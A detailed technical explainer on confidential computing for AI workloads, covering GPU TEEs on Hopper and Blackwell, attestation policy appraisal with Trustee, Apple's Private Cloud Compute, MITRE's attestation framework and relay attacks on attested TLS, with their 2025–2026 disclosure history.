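On Hopper, eight-GPU servers use a mode called Protected PCIe. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that all eight GPUs are assigned to a single confidential VM. The VM also receives the four NVSwitches, and according to NVIDIA's release notes, no other arrangement works. Traffic between the CPU and GPUs is encrypted, but traffic over NVLink is not. According to its announcement of the mode, NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. It also extended attestation to the switches.

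Because one VM has the whole server, no other customer shares its NVLink connections, but somebody with physical access could still tap them. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, confirms this and calls the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It adds that an attacker would need a rare protocol analyser, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. These obstacles would deter a technician with brief access to the server room, but they protect less against a provider that owns the boards.

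Blackwell, the next generation, has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but software support came later than the chips. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reports that NVLink does not appear in an eight-GPU confidential VM, and later confirms that encrypted NVLink works on B200 GPUs with driver version 590.

| | Hopper, one GPU | Hopper, eight GPUs (Protected PCIe) | Blackwell, up to eight GPUs |
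|---|---|---|---|
| VM's main memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| PCIe between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not in use | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Behind a firewall, unencrypted | Behind a firewall, unencrypted | Behind a firewall; sources differ on encryption |

The GPU's main memory, called HBM, sits in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that Blackwell encrypts HBM as well. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Blackwell's new NVLink encryption but do not mention HBM encryption, so a customer who needs it should confirm it with NVIDIA.

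PCIe encryption also has limits. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the sender encrypts data and places it in a bounce buffer, a shared area that the host can see, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's commands to the GPU's control processor and found that the contents were encrypted but the metadata was readable. A host that changed the metadata might reorder, repeat or drop commands. The duration of larger transfers also hinted at their size. The team could not assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed.

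Newer hardware can avoid the bounce buffer. The TDISP standard lets a VM give a device access to its private memory after checking the device, and a companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must support both standards.

### Joining the CPU and GPU evidence

Suppose a dishonest provider has two servers. Server A runs a genuine confidential VM, but its GPU has confidential mode turned off. Server B has a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The provider sends the hospital the CPU report from A and the GPU report from B. Both reports pass every check, but B's GPU never handles the records. If the software in A's VM does not check its own GPU, the records go to A's unprotected GPU. This is a mix-and-match attack, and verifiers can link the CPU and GPU evidence in three ways to defend against it.

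The simplest approach is to put the same nonce in both reports. This stops the provider from using an old GPU report, but the provider can still forward a new nonce to either server A or server B. A shared nonce therefore shows that both reports are recent, but not that they come from the same server.

Nesting the GPU's report in the CPU's gives a stronger link. The software in the VM collects the GPU's report and puts it, or a hash of it, in the field of the CPU report that the VM can fill with any data. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe a commercial network that does this on servers owned by anonymous providers. A checking party sends a nonce, and the VM gathers NVIDIA's attestation output for its GPUs, adds details of the machine and embeds the result in its TDX quote. They write that the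 payload itself goes into the field, but the field is 64 bytes, too small for much more than a hash.

A nested quote shows that the measured VM presented this GPU report. To rule out the attack, the hospital also needs to know that the VM's software accepts reports only from the GPU at the other end of its own SPDM session. Software that accepted a report from the network would sign for server B's GPU. The measured code in the VM therefore provides the protection, and nesting lets an outsider see its result.

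Intel Trust Authority can issue a single token that covers both the CPU and the GPUs. Software in the VM collects the CPU and GPU evidence separately and submits both together. Intel checks the TDX quote, gets a verdict on the GPUs from NRAS, and includes it in its own signed token. The hospital then has only one signature to check and one format to parse. However, the combined token does not by itself prove that the CPU and GPUs are in the same server, so the hospital still has to recognise the VM's measurements.

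The policy also has to check the whole token. In Intel's sample, every GPU passes, but the TDX part gives the platform's status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. A policy that checked only the overall GPU verdict would accept this server.

If the provider swaps the GPU after the check, the replacement lacks the session keys and cannot decrypt what the VM sends. Resetting the original GPU destroys its keys, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

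### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, report the most detailed performance measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Their server had two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs, and they ran each workload with and without protection on the same disks and GPUs. They did not time attestation or start-up, or test whether the protection works.

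Chrapek and colleagues tested Hopper by running Llama2 7B, a small language model, on one H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, with and without confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the company's own test on a B300 server, a later Blackwell model.

| Source | Hardware | Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4–8% |
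| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training, 16-bit or mixed precision | 11–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

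NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. The average over the fourteen settings in its throughput table is about 96%.

Calculation on the GPU hardly slows down at all. The overhead comes from communication, starting with the instructions that the CPU sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one piece of work took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. One common program for serving language models, vLLM, makes about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, so the expected delay is

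185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms per step.

The measured delay was 2.28 ms, on top of a normal step of 4.51 ms. Bundling many submissions into one removes most of it. The 34–39% loss in the table has a related cause: in confidential mode, the serving software had to wait while each new piece of text was copied back from the GPU. A patch that moved this copying to a separate worker almost eliminated the loss. A customer who measures a large slowdown should therefore check the software version before blaming the hardware.

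With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software cannot remove. It reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers by 11–18% and raised the delay for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. For operations that combine results from all the GPUs, Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10%, but the drop they measured, from 185 to 156 GB/s, is 16%. Training depends heavily on these operations, which explains its higher overhead. With 8-bit numbers, each training step took 24% longer.

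The loss shrinks as the agent's answers get longer, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the input and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more text. On eight B200s with inputs of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and 32 simultaneous requests, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. For the hospital's discharge letters of 500 to 1,000 tokens, it would be between 7% and 10%. The measurements come from single runs with an error of about two percentage points, and repeated runs at 2,048 tokens gave the 3% loss shown in the table.

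Confidential mode adds far more overhead when a model is split across servers. It blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data has to pass through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues put the resulting limit for Hopper at 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s without protection. Blackwell has the same restriction, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure its effect.

A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama2 7B in CPU-only TEEs and usually lost less than 10% of throughput on a single processor. At small batch sizes (few requests at once), the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential VM on Intel processors. The costs evened out at a batch size of 128, and longer inputs also favoured the GPU. A hospital that drafts a few letters at a time with a 7-billion-parameter model could save money and avoid having to attest a GPU.

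### Other accelerators and whole racks

In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues described NVIDIA's technology as the only accelerator TEE reaching the market on a large scale. Gu and colleagues point to research on other designs for IPUs (Graphcore's AI processors) and NPUs (chips specialised for neural networks). Intel's combined attestation lists only NVIDIA GPUs. Other accelerators could use SPDM and TDISP, which are open to any manufacturer, but each maker would still have to supply its own certificates, manifests and revocation service.

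NVIDIA also sells racks in which NVLink connects GPUs across many trays. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers the switch trays of its GB200 racks, where a single tray contains several attesters. Separate security chips sign evidence about the firmware of the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the tray's own CPU and each of two NVSwitches. A TPM covers the bootloaders and some firmware settings. The management controller can collect all of this evidence except the TPM's, which a verifier has to fetch over a different interface.

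Both interfaces require a login on the management network, so a cloud customer would normally depend on the provider to pass the evidence along. The customer can detect any changes to it by checking the signatures. Freshness needs more care, because in one interface the nonce is optional and the management controller generates its own if the caller omits it.

This evidence establishes which firmware the switches have, but not whether the data passing through them is encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one VM, far fewer than the 72 in a full rack. Because of Intel's limit of eight reports per request, a 72-GPU rack would also need nine requests, and the hospital would have to establish separately that the nine tokens belong to one system. NVIDIA says on its product page *Confidential AI Solutions* that its newer Vera Rubin NVL72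 extends confidential computing to the whole rack at close to unencrypted speed.

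## How evidence is checked and turned into a decision

Before the hospital sends patient records to the rented server, a verifier has to appraise the server's signed reports, that is, judge them against a policy. *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), cloud operator kvant's account of its own platform, explains why a valid signature is not enough. Without reference values to compare against, the verifier can't tell that a correctly signed report came from a VM with a modified kernel.

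### One appraisal from start to finish

Suppose the hospital's agent runs under Confidential Containers, an open-source project that gives each Kubernetes pod its own confidential VM. The server has an AMD processor, and the agent needs a key to decrypt the records. An appraisal can run like this:

1. The verifier checks the report's signature and follows the certificates up to AMD's root key. Until this succeeds, anyone could have written the report.
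2. It checks whether AMD has revoked any certificate in the chain.
3. It checks the nonce, recomputing the hash in REPORT_DATA if the VM combined the nonce with a public key.
4. It checks that debug mode is off. With debug mode on, the host can read the VM's memory, although the hardware is genuine and signs as usual.
5. It compares each firmware version with the minimum in the policy.
6. It compares the launch measurement with the reference values.
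7. It signs a result.
8. A key service applies a second policy to the result, here including a hash of the VM's configuration file, and releases or withholds the key.

Google's Confidential Space, a ready-made VM image for running containers, comes in production and debug versions. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, a policy can accept only the production version by requiring the debug status "disabled-since-boot". Checking who made the image would not keep the debug version out, because Google makes both.

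The table applies the hospital's policy to three pods. All values are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

| Check | Policy | Pod 1 | Pod 2 | Pod 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Ends at AMD's root key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revoked certificates | None | None | None | None |
| Nonce | 6f1c | 6f1c | 6f1c | 6f1c |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Firmware versions | At least 4, 0, 22, 213 | 4, 0, 23, 213 | 5, 0, 21, 215 | 4, 0, 23, 213 |
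| Launch measurement | a41f or 7c02 | a41f | a41f | 7c02 |
| Configuration hash | 5be9 | 5be9 | 5be9 | e830 |
| Key | | Released | Withheld | Withheld |

Every signature in Pod 2's evidence is valid, because AMD issues certificates for old firmware versions too, but the pod must still fail. Its SEV-SNP firmware, the third number, is version 21, and the hospital requires at least 22 because, in this example, version 22 fixes a serious flaw. The newer bootloader and microcode don't make up for the old firmware. A policy that added up the four numbers would wrongly admit Pod 2, because its total is 241 and the minimum is 239.

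Pod 3 also has valid signatures, and its launch measurement is on the list, but a cluster administrator has edited its configuration file. The host supplies this file, called init-data, when it starts the VM. In kvant's setup, it contains the verifier's address and certificate, the keys that may sign container images, and the requests that the VM accepts from the host. The edited file allows the command that runs programs inside a pod, which would let the administrator read the records.

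The edit shows up in the evidence because the host must commit to a hash of the file at launch, and the processor includes this hash in the signed report. According to Edgeless Systems, which makes a similar product called Contrast, software inside the VM then checks that the file matches the hash, so the host can't commit to one file and supply another.

kvant describes the hash as part of the launch measurement. According to Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee*, the project's documentation for its verifier, it has a field of its own, named HostData on AMD. The difference matters, since a policy that compared only launch measurements would give Pod 3 the key. The approved file also has to forbid the host from replacing these rules later. Otherwise the host could start the VM with the right file and loosen the rules afterwards.

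### Key release in Trustee

Trustee, the verifier of Confidential Containers, consists of three services. The Key Broker Service receives requests and holds the secrets or fetches them from another store. The Attestation Service appraises evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service supplies the values to compare it with.

Inside the pod's VM, a program called the Attestation Agent collects the evidence and nests any GPU evidence in the CPU's report. It sends everything to the key broker, which passes it to the Attestation Service. The service uses code specific to each hardware type to check the signatures and extract the measurements and version numbers. It then uses an attestation policy to compare these with the reference values, and returns a signed token with a separate verdict for each device.

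The key broker then runs a resource policy, whose inputs are the token and the name of the requested secret. Confidential Containers separates this policy from the attestation policy because the attestation policy depends on how the VM boots, while the resource policy depends on what the hospital wants to protect. Most users can therefore keep the default attestation policy, and the hospital can make its resource policy stricter for patient records than for a letter template.

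The token contains a grade for the device of affirming, warning, contraindicated or none, following a draft IETF standard. Each grade is based on claims about things such as hardware, executables and configuration. Each claim has a numeric value, where 2 to 31 counts as affirming, 32 to 95 as a warning and 96 or more as contraindicated. A sample policy in Red Hat's *7.13. Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, a page from the Korean edition of its manual, starts with 33 for executables, 97 for hardware and 36 for configuration. A device therefore starts as contraindicated, and its values improve only if it matches the policy's rules.

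With a policy of this kind, Pod 2's old firmware would leave its hardware claim at 97. Pod 3 would get an affirming verdict, since its hardware and boot software are fine, and only the resource policy would stop it:

> Release the records key only if the CPU is affirming, the GPU is affirming and the configuration hash is 5be9.

Testing for exact claim numbers is riskier than testing the grade. One of Confidential Containers' sample resource policies requires the executables claim to be exactly 2, but Red Hat's sample attestation policy sets it to 3, so a customer who combined them would lock out healthy pods.

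The default resource policy is much more dangerous. According to the Confidential Containers documentation, it releases any secret to any requester whose evidence doesn't come from the built-in test program. The requester therefore needs a TEE but can run any software in it, so Pods 2 and 3 would both get the key. A quick test can easily miss this problem. In the tutorial in NVIDIA's *Attestation*, the user requests a secret using an ordinary computer, and Trustee correctly returns "Access denied by policy". This refusal shows only that the services are running and that the test program's fake evidence doesn't work. To test the policy, the hospital would need to send a request from a genuine confidential VM running the wrong software.

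### Where reference values come from

According to kvant, managing reference values takes more effort than writing policy code in most deployments. Firmware values come from the manufacturer, as with NVIDIA's signed manifests for GPUs. Trustee's reference value service can read several manifest formats and generally expects signed messages. It also accepts unsigned values in a simple sample format that is enabled by default. The key broker's command-line tool uses this format but requires an administrator's key.

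The company that built the VM image could send the hospital the expected launch measurement, but the hospital would have to take it on trust. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file, so the hospital, or a consultant it hires, can build the image and calculate the expected measurement independently. To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove timestamps and other small variations. A matching hash shows that the image came from the published source, but somebody still has to read that source to check what the code does.

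Container images need a different method, because the VM downloads them after launch. In kvant's design, software inside the VM checks each image's signature against the keys listed in init-data and refuses to start an image that fails. An attacker who takes over the image registry can't substitute a malicious image without a matching signing key, and the hospital doesn't need a new reference value for every release. But the VM will accept any image the developer has ever signed, including an old version with a known flaw, unless the policy also lists the permitted hashes.

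With all of these methods, a supplier could still give one customer a special version with its own valid signature, and nobody else would see it. A transparency log addresses this by recording releases in a public list to which its operator can only add entries. The operator typically hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one root hash remains. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the root, so anyone who saved an earlier root can detect it. Showing that an entry belongs to a log of *n* entries takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes, or 20 for a million entries.

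### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, in which Apple records the measurements of all code that runs on PCC in a public log. An iPhone chooses only servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log, and it encrypts its request so that only those servers can read it. The phone acts as both verifier and relying party.

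Apple also publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or by the time an update replaces the release if that comes sooner. Phones can therefore send data to software that no outsider has inspected yet. The log doesn't prevent a bad release in that period, but Apple can't remove the release afterwards without detection. Outsiders mostly have to study compiled programs, because Apple publishes source code only for some security-critical parts.

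Researchers can run PCC software on a Mac in a virtual research environment. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used it to find a flaw in the code that sets up PCC servers, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, the public record of the flaw, lists it as fixed in PCC release 5E290.3.

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. InfoQ (2026) describes the rollout as a preview that runs alongside Apple's servers, with an updated security guide planned for later in the year. Apple says it will also publish all the binaries for these servers and gradually introduce the full set of protections during the summer preview.

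The expansion to Google Cloud partly answers a criticism from Trail of Bits. Its *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. On its own servers, Apple makes the chip, certifies its key, writes the software and publishes the log. For components on Google Cloud that could leak user data, Apple now requires attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen key should no longer be enough to fake a server. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, which helps against an attacker who buys the same model of server and runs it at home. However, Apple still decides which software iPhones accept and writes the code on the phone that does the checking.

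### MITRE's three layers

Trustee's users and Apple each write their own rules. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) propose a common structure in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, wrote the framework with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. Draft 0.9.6 appeared in May 2026 and was open for comment until 31 August. The framework sets requirements for products but does not test any.

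| Layer | What it asks | Examples of evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with good firmware? | Signed hardware report, firmware versions, debug status | Pass, fail |
| 1. GPU, where present | Is the GPU genuine and in confidential mode? | GPU report | Pass, fail, not applicable |
| 2. Image | Is the loaded software the intended software? | Container hashes and signatures, IMA's list of files loaded at boot | Pass, fail |
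| 3. Run time | Is the software still intact and behaving as expected? | Kernel checks, new processes, network connections | Pass, alert, fail |

The run-time layer has separate verdicts for the kernel and for applications. If the verdicts are ranked pass < alert < fail, the rule for combining them amounts to

overall verdict = worst verdict among the active layers.

If one of a machine's eight GPUs fails attestation, the whole machine fails. An alert leaves the machine trusted but notifies its owner, which lets operators learn what normal behaviour looks like before they enforce a profile. Layer 1 has no alerts, so raising the minimum firmware version would immediately cut off every server without the update. Operators would have to update the servers before changing the policy.

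Customers can set the reference values and behaviour profiles but can't change how the verdicts are combined. This makes an overall "pass" easier to compare between suppliers. However, layers that a supplier has switched off count as not applicable, so a machine that checks only its platform and image can pass just like one that checks everything. Spina and colleagues therefore require the machine to disclose its active layers. A hospital that reads only the overall verdict would miss this difference. The hospital should also mark the GPU as required, because otherwise a missing GPU report doesn't count as a failure.

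### A baseline that tenants cannot override

Most of the checks described so far protect the customer from the host. Spina and colleagues also consider a malicious insider at the customer who has valid credentials to deploy software. Suppose the platform's vendor has approved a kernel with hash K1, and the insider wants to run a modified kernel with hash K2. If the verifier merged everyone's reference values into one list, the insider could add K2 and the modified kernel would pass.

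The framework prevents this by splitting the reference values, which it calls a baseline, into two tiers. The vendor defines the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software. The customer, or tenant, defines the values for its own applications. The verifier has to tell the tiers apart by some reliable means, such as separate signing keys. When it checks the kernel, it uses only values signed by the vendor. It therefore compares K2 with K1, finds that they don't match and fails layer 2, whatever the insider has signed.

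The protection has a drawback for a customer that distrusts its cloud provider. If the provider is also the platform vendor, it decides which kernel can read the hospital's data. The hospital could reduce this risk by requiring a kernel from another vendor or one that it can rebuild from source.

### Three kinds of trust anchor

A valid report can reach the hospital directly from the chip or through an intermediary service. Spina and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trust anchor by what lies between the chip and the hospital.

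| Trust anchor | Example | Whom the hospital trusts for this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon-rooted | The hospital's own Trustee checks an AMD report | AMD's certificates |
| Provider-mediated | Google Cloud checks the report and issues a token | The chip maker's certificates, and Google to check them honestly |
| Vendor-service-mediated | NVIDIA's attestation service issues a token for a GPU | NVIDIA, both for its certificates and for running the service |

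The draft doesn't rank these three kinds, and one machine can use several. Each relying party chooses which to accept. A company that already trusts its cloud provider might accept all three. The suggested default for members of the public is to accept only silicon-rooted evidence, because they didn't choose the provider.

That default would cause trouble for many AI services. A patient who followed it would have to reject a server whose GPU evidence arrives as a token from NVIDIA's service. Under the draft's definition, the user trusts the chip maker's certificates "and nothing else" along the way. Whether local checks would meet that definition is debatable, because NVIDIA's local verifier still relies on the company's online services.

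### Who verifies the verifier

Whoever controls the verifier can approve any machine. Confidential Containers suggests running Trustee on a local server, with a trusted third party or in another TEE.

If the hospital runs Trustee locally, the cloud provider has no part in the decision. The hospital then depends on its own administrators, and especially on keeping Trustee's administrator key secure, because anyone who has the key can replace both policies and the reference values. The standard Docker installation generates this key and leaves it in a file, so the hospital should move it somewhere safer before using the system for real records.

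kvant puts Trustee in another TEE, built on IBM's LinuxONE machines, and calls the result "close to unbreakable". The move does keep the cluster's administrators out of the verifier's memory. It also means that a flaw in AMD's TEE wouldn't expose the verifier itself, although a stolen AMD key could still deceive it about the pods. But somebody has to check the IBM machine's evidence before trusting it, and that check needs a safe place to run as well. The practical gain is in numbers: an employee can check one verifier carefully from a trusted computer, and the verifier can then check thousands of pods. The administrator key remains just as powerful as before.

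Spina and colleagues do the comparison on the machine being checked. Their appraiser runs inside or next to the TEE and sends out only signed verdicts, because checking a running kernel can involve gigabytes of private memory. The draft allows the appraiser to be a container in the same VM or a service at a higher privilege level. The higher level is much safer, since a container depends on the kernel it checks. As with NVIDIA's local verifier, the VM's measurements have to cover the appraiser.

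An outside company can also check the evidence. InfoQ reports that DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, provides attestation for Google's confidential VMs independently of Google's checks. DigiCert has less reason than Google to hide a fault in Google's servers. Its service fits none of the framework's three kinds of trust anchor, because DigiCert is neither the cloud provider nor the chip maker.

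Audits cover matters that a hash can't, such as how staff enrol new servers. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes the accounting firm Ernst & Young's examination of how Apple provisions PCC. The examination covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. Google relied on an external auditor for the first release of its own service, Private AI Compute, and planned to add more ways for outsiders to verify the service in later releases. An auditor's report describes a past period, and the hospital's software can't check it before each connection.

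The hospital's best choice is a local Trustee with reference values from its own builds, if it has the staff to maintain them. A smaller clinic would probably manage the keys and updates badly, so it would do better with an outside verifier that has no stake in the servers.

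## Tying the evidence to the connection

A verifier can approve one machine while the hospital's records go to another. The records travel over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. An ordinary TLS certificate shows that a server controls a domain name, while attestation evidence shows that a genuine TEE somewhere has loaded the approved software. In attested TLS, the server presents evidence as part of the encrypted connection, but this helps only if the evidence comes from the machine that holds the connection's keys. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) uses the term channel binding for this link between the evidence and the connection.

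### Relay and diversion attacks

In a relay attack, a machine passes off another machine's evidence as its own. Suppose a dishonest provider puts an ordinary server between the hospital and a genuine confidential VM:

1. The hospital opens a TLS connection, which reaches the provider's server, and sends a nonce.
2. The provider's server opens a second connection to the genuine VM and forwards the nonce.
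3. The VM returns valid evidence that includes the nonce.
4. The provider's server passes this evidence to the hospital.
5. The hospital's verifier approves it. The hospital sends the records over the first connection, and the provider's server decrypts them.

The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the genuine VM has just signed it. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced the RA-TLS design, already warned that a compromised endpoint could claim the properties of a third machine.

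In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to a machine that the hospital did not mean to reach. If that machine is a genuine TEE running the approved software, it has valid evidence of its own. Slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, give two reasons why this works. Some designs use evidence in place of an ordinary certificate, so nothing authenticates the server's name. The measurement also leaves out the hostname, so a machine in another data centre looks the same. Location matters because whoever has physical custody of a server can attack its chips.

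### Before, during or after the handshake

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. In the current version, TLS 1.3, it runs like this:

1. The client sends a random number and a key share *g*<sup>x</sup>, computed from a secret number *x*.
2. The server replies with its own key share *g*<sup>y</sup>. Both sides can now compute the shared secret *g*<sup>xy</sup>, which an eavesdropper can't, and they derive handshake keys from it.
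3. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the messages so far, and a closing message called Finished. The signature shows that the server holds the certificate's private key.
4. Both sides derive application traffic keys, which encrypt the actual data.

*Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026), a taxonomy written for the IETF, sorts attested TLS designs by whether attestation happens before, during or after the TLS handshake.

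| Timing | How it works | Main attraction | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The server prepares the evidence in advance, for instance inside its certificate | Few changes to TLS software | Replay, diversion |
| During | The server produces evidence for the client's nonce and sends it with the certificate | The client has a verdict before it sends any data | Diversion, relay |
| After | The client asks for evidence over the finished connection | The evidence can cover a secret that only this connection has | None listed |

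The last column comes from *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, slides in which Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) summarise their security analysis. The empty entry for attestation after the handshake is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have studied that approach less.

### Three levels of binding

Sardar and his co-authors define a strong link by comparing the two ends of a connection. Suppose the client accepts a piece of evidence on a connection with secret *s*<sub>client</sub>, and the server produced that evidence on a connection with secret *s*<sub>server</sub>. The evidence is bound to the connection if this always implies

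*s*<sub>client</sub> = *s*<sub>server</sub>.

A relay attack involves two connections, so the secrets differ and the condition fails. The strength of the guarantee depends on which secret the condition uses.

| Level | Secret | Handshake messages it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret *g*<sup>xy</sup> | The two key shares |
| 2 | The client's handshake traffic key | The complete first message from each side |
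| 3 | The client's application traffic key | Everything up to the server's Finished message |

A design that meets one level also meets the levels below it. The hospital needs level 3 because its records are encrypted with the application traffic key. The client's handshake key protects only the client's Finished message, and the two sides derive that key before the server has authenticated itself.

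When attestation happens during the handshake, the evidence can't cover the application key. The key depends on every message up to the server's Finished, including the one that carries the evidence, so it doesn't exist until the server has sent the evidence.

### Seven mechanisms and a proposed fix

The researchers tested existing designs with ProVerif, a tool that treats the cryptography as unbreakable and searches for attacks on the protocol that intercept, alter and recombine messages. Each design puts a different value in the report field that the VM can fill freely. Sardar and colleagues list seven such values in the September 2026 version of their IETF draft.

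| Value in the evidence | Known users |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's earlier design |
| Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
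| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

An attacker can forward a random number or nonce to a genuine machine, as in the relay above. TLS derives the early exporter from the client's first message, before the server has contributed anything, so this value can't show who is at the server's end.

It is better for the genuine VM to create a temporary TLS key pair and put the public key in its evidence. The attacker's server then also needs the private key to sign the handshake. If the attacker steals the private key, the attack works again. The attacker's server forwards the nonce, receives evidence containing the VM's public key, and signs its own handshake with the stolen key. The hospital sees a fresh nonce, a matching public key and a valid signature, but it has agreed its encryption keys with the attacker.

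All seven mechanisms failed. Sardar (2026) reported in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a March 2026 message to IETF mailing lists, that none of the mechanisms tested by then reached even level 1. The team's proposed fix adds a binding value and changes the message in which the server signs the handshake. This reaches level 2, which they believe is the most that attestation during the handshake can achieve without breaking other properties of TLS, so they advise developers to attest after the handshake instead.

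The proof has limits. It covers connections in which only the server authenticates itself, so it makes no claim about two AI agents that attest to each other. It also covers only the mechanisms on the list. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a different one, TLSLatch, which puts this value in the evidence:

*b* = *H*(server role, group, *g*<sup>y</sup>),

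where "group" is the mathematical setting that both sides agreed for the key exchange. The client computes *b* from the key share it received and compares the two. An attacker who substitutes another key share produces a different *b*, and one who forwards the genuine share can't compute the shared secret without *y*. A stolen certificate key alone would not defeat this check. However, the VM must sign only for key shares from its own active connections, or an attacker could ask it to sign theirs. TLSLatch relies on software inside the VM to enforce this rule, so the hospital has to trust the VM's kernel and TLS library.

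### From disclosure to changed products

The findings led to a series of advisories, public notices about security flaws. Severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to a vendor |
| 14 December 2025 | The vendor acknowledges it |
| 11 January 2026 | The researchers inform the IETF |
| 27 February | Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, publicly acknowledges the attack |
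| 23–26 March | Cocos AI publishes an advisory (7.8), followed by CVE-2026-33697 (7.5) |
| 17–22 July | The Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation is declared vulnerable and then archived |
| 23 July | The authors of an IETF draft for attestation during the handshake withdraw it |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory on relay attacks (7.4) |
| 16 August | Cocos AI publishes two critical advisories (9.1 each) |
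| 3–6 September | Privasys, another vendor, publishes seven advisories and moves two products to attestation after the handshake |

According to *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the original flaw affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. One of the August advisories describes a simpler mistake that let Cocos AI on AMD machines accept evidence with empty or missing REPORT_DATA. Such evidence is not tied to any connection, whatever binding mechanism the protocol specifies.

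Sardar and colleagues list 14 entries, but these cover fewer separate flaws, since three are records of the same Cocos AI flaw: the vendor's advisory, the CVE and an entry in the EU's vulnerability database. Another entry, an Edgeless Systems advisory scored at 9.0 or above, is titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions". Judging by that title, it concerns which software the policy accepts, and moving attestation to after the handshake wouldn't fix it.

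Sardar and colleagues report that Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Contrast were both still vulnerable in September 2026. The evidence is stronger for Contrast because Edgeless Systems has itself published an advisory on relay attacks. For Meta, the claim is based on the researchers' analysis of its published design. IETF records show that the August version of the draft listed Meta as using only the client's TLS random number. The September version lists an updated Meta specification that combines an attestation nonce with the server's public key. This makes an attack harder because the attacker would need to steal a key as well as forward a number, but the combination is still one of the seven that failed.

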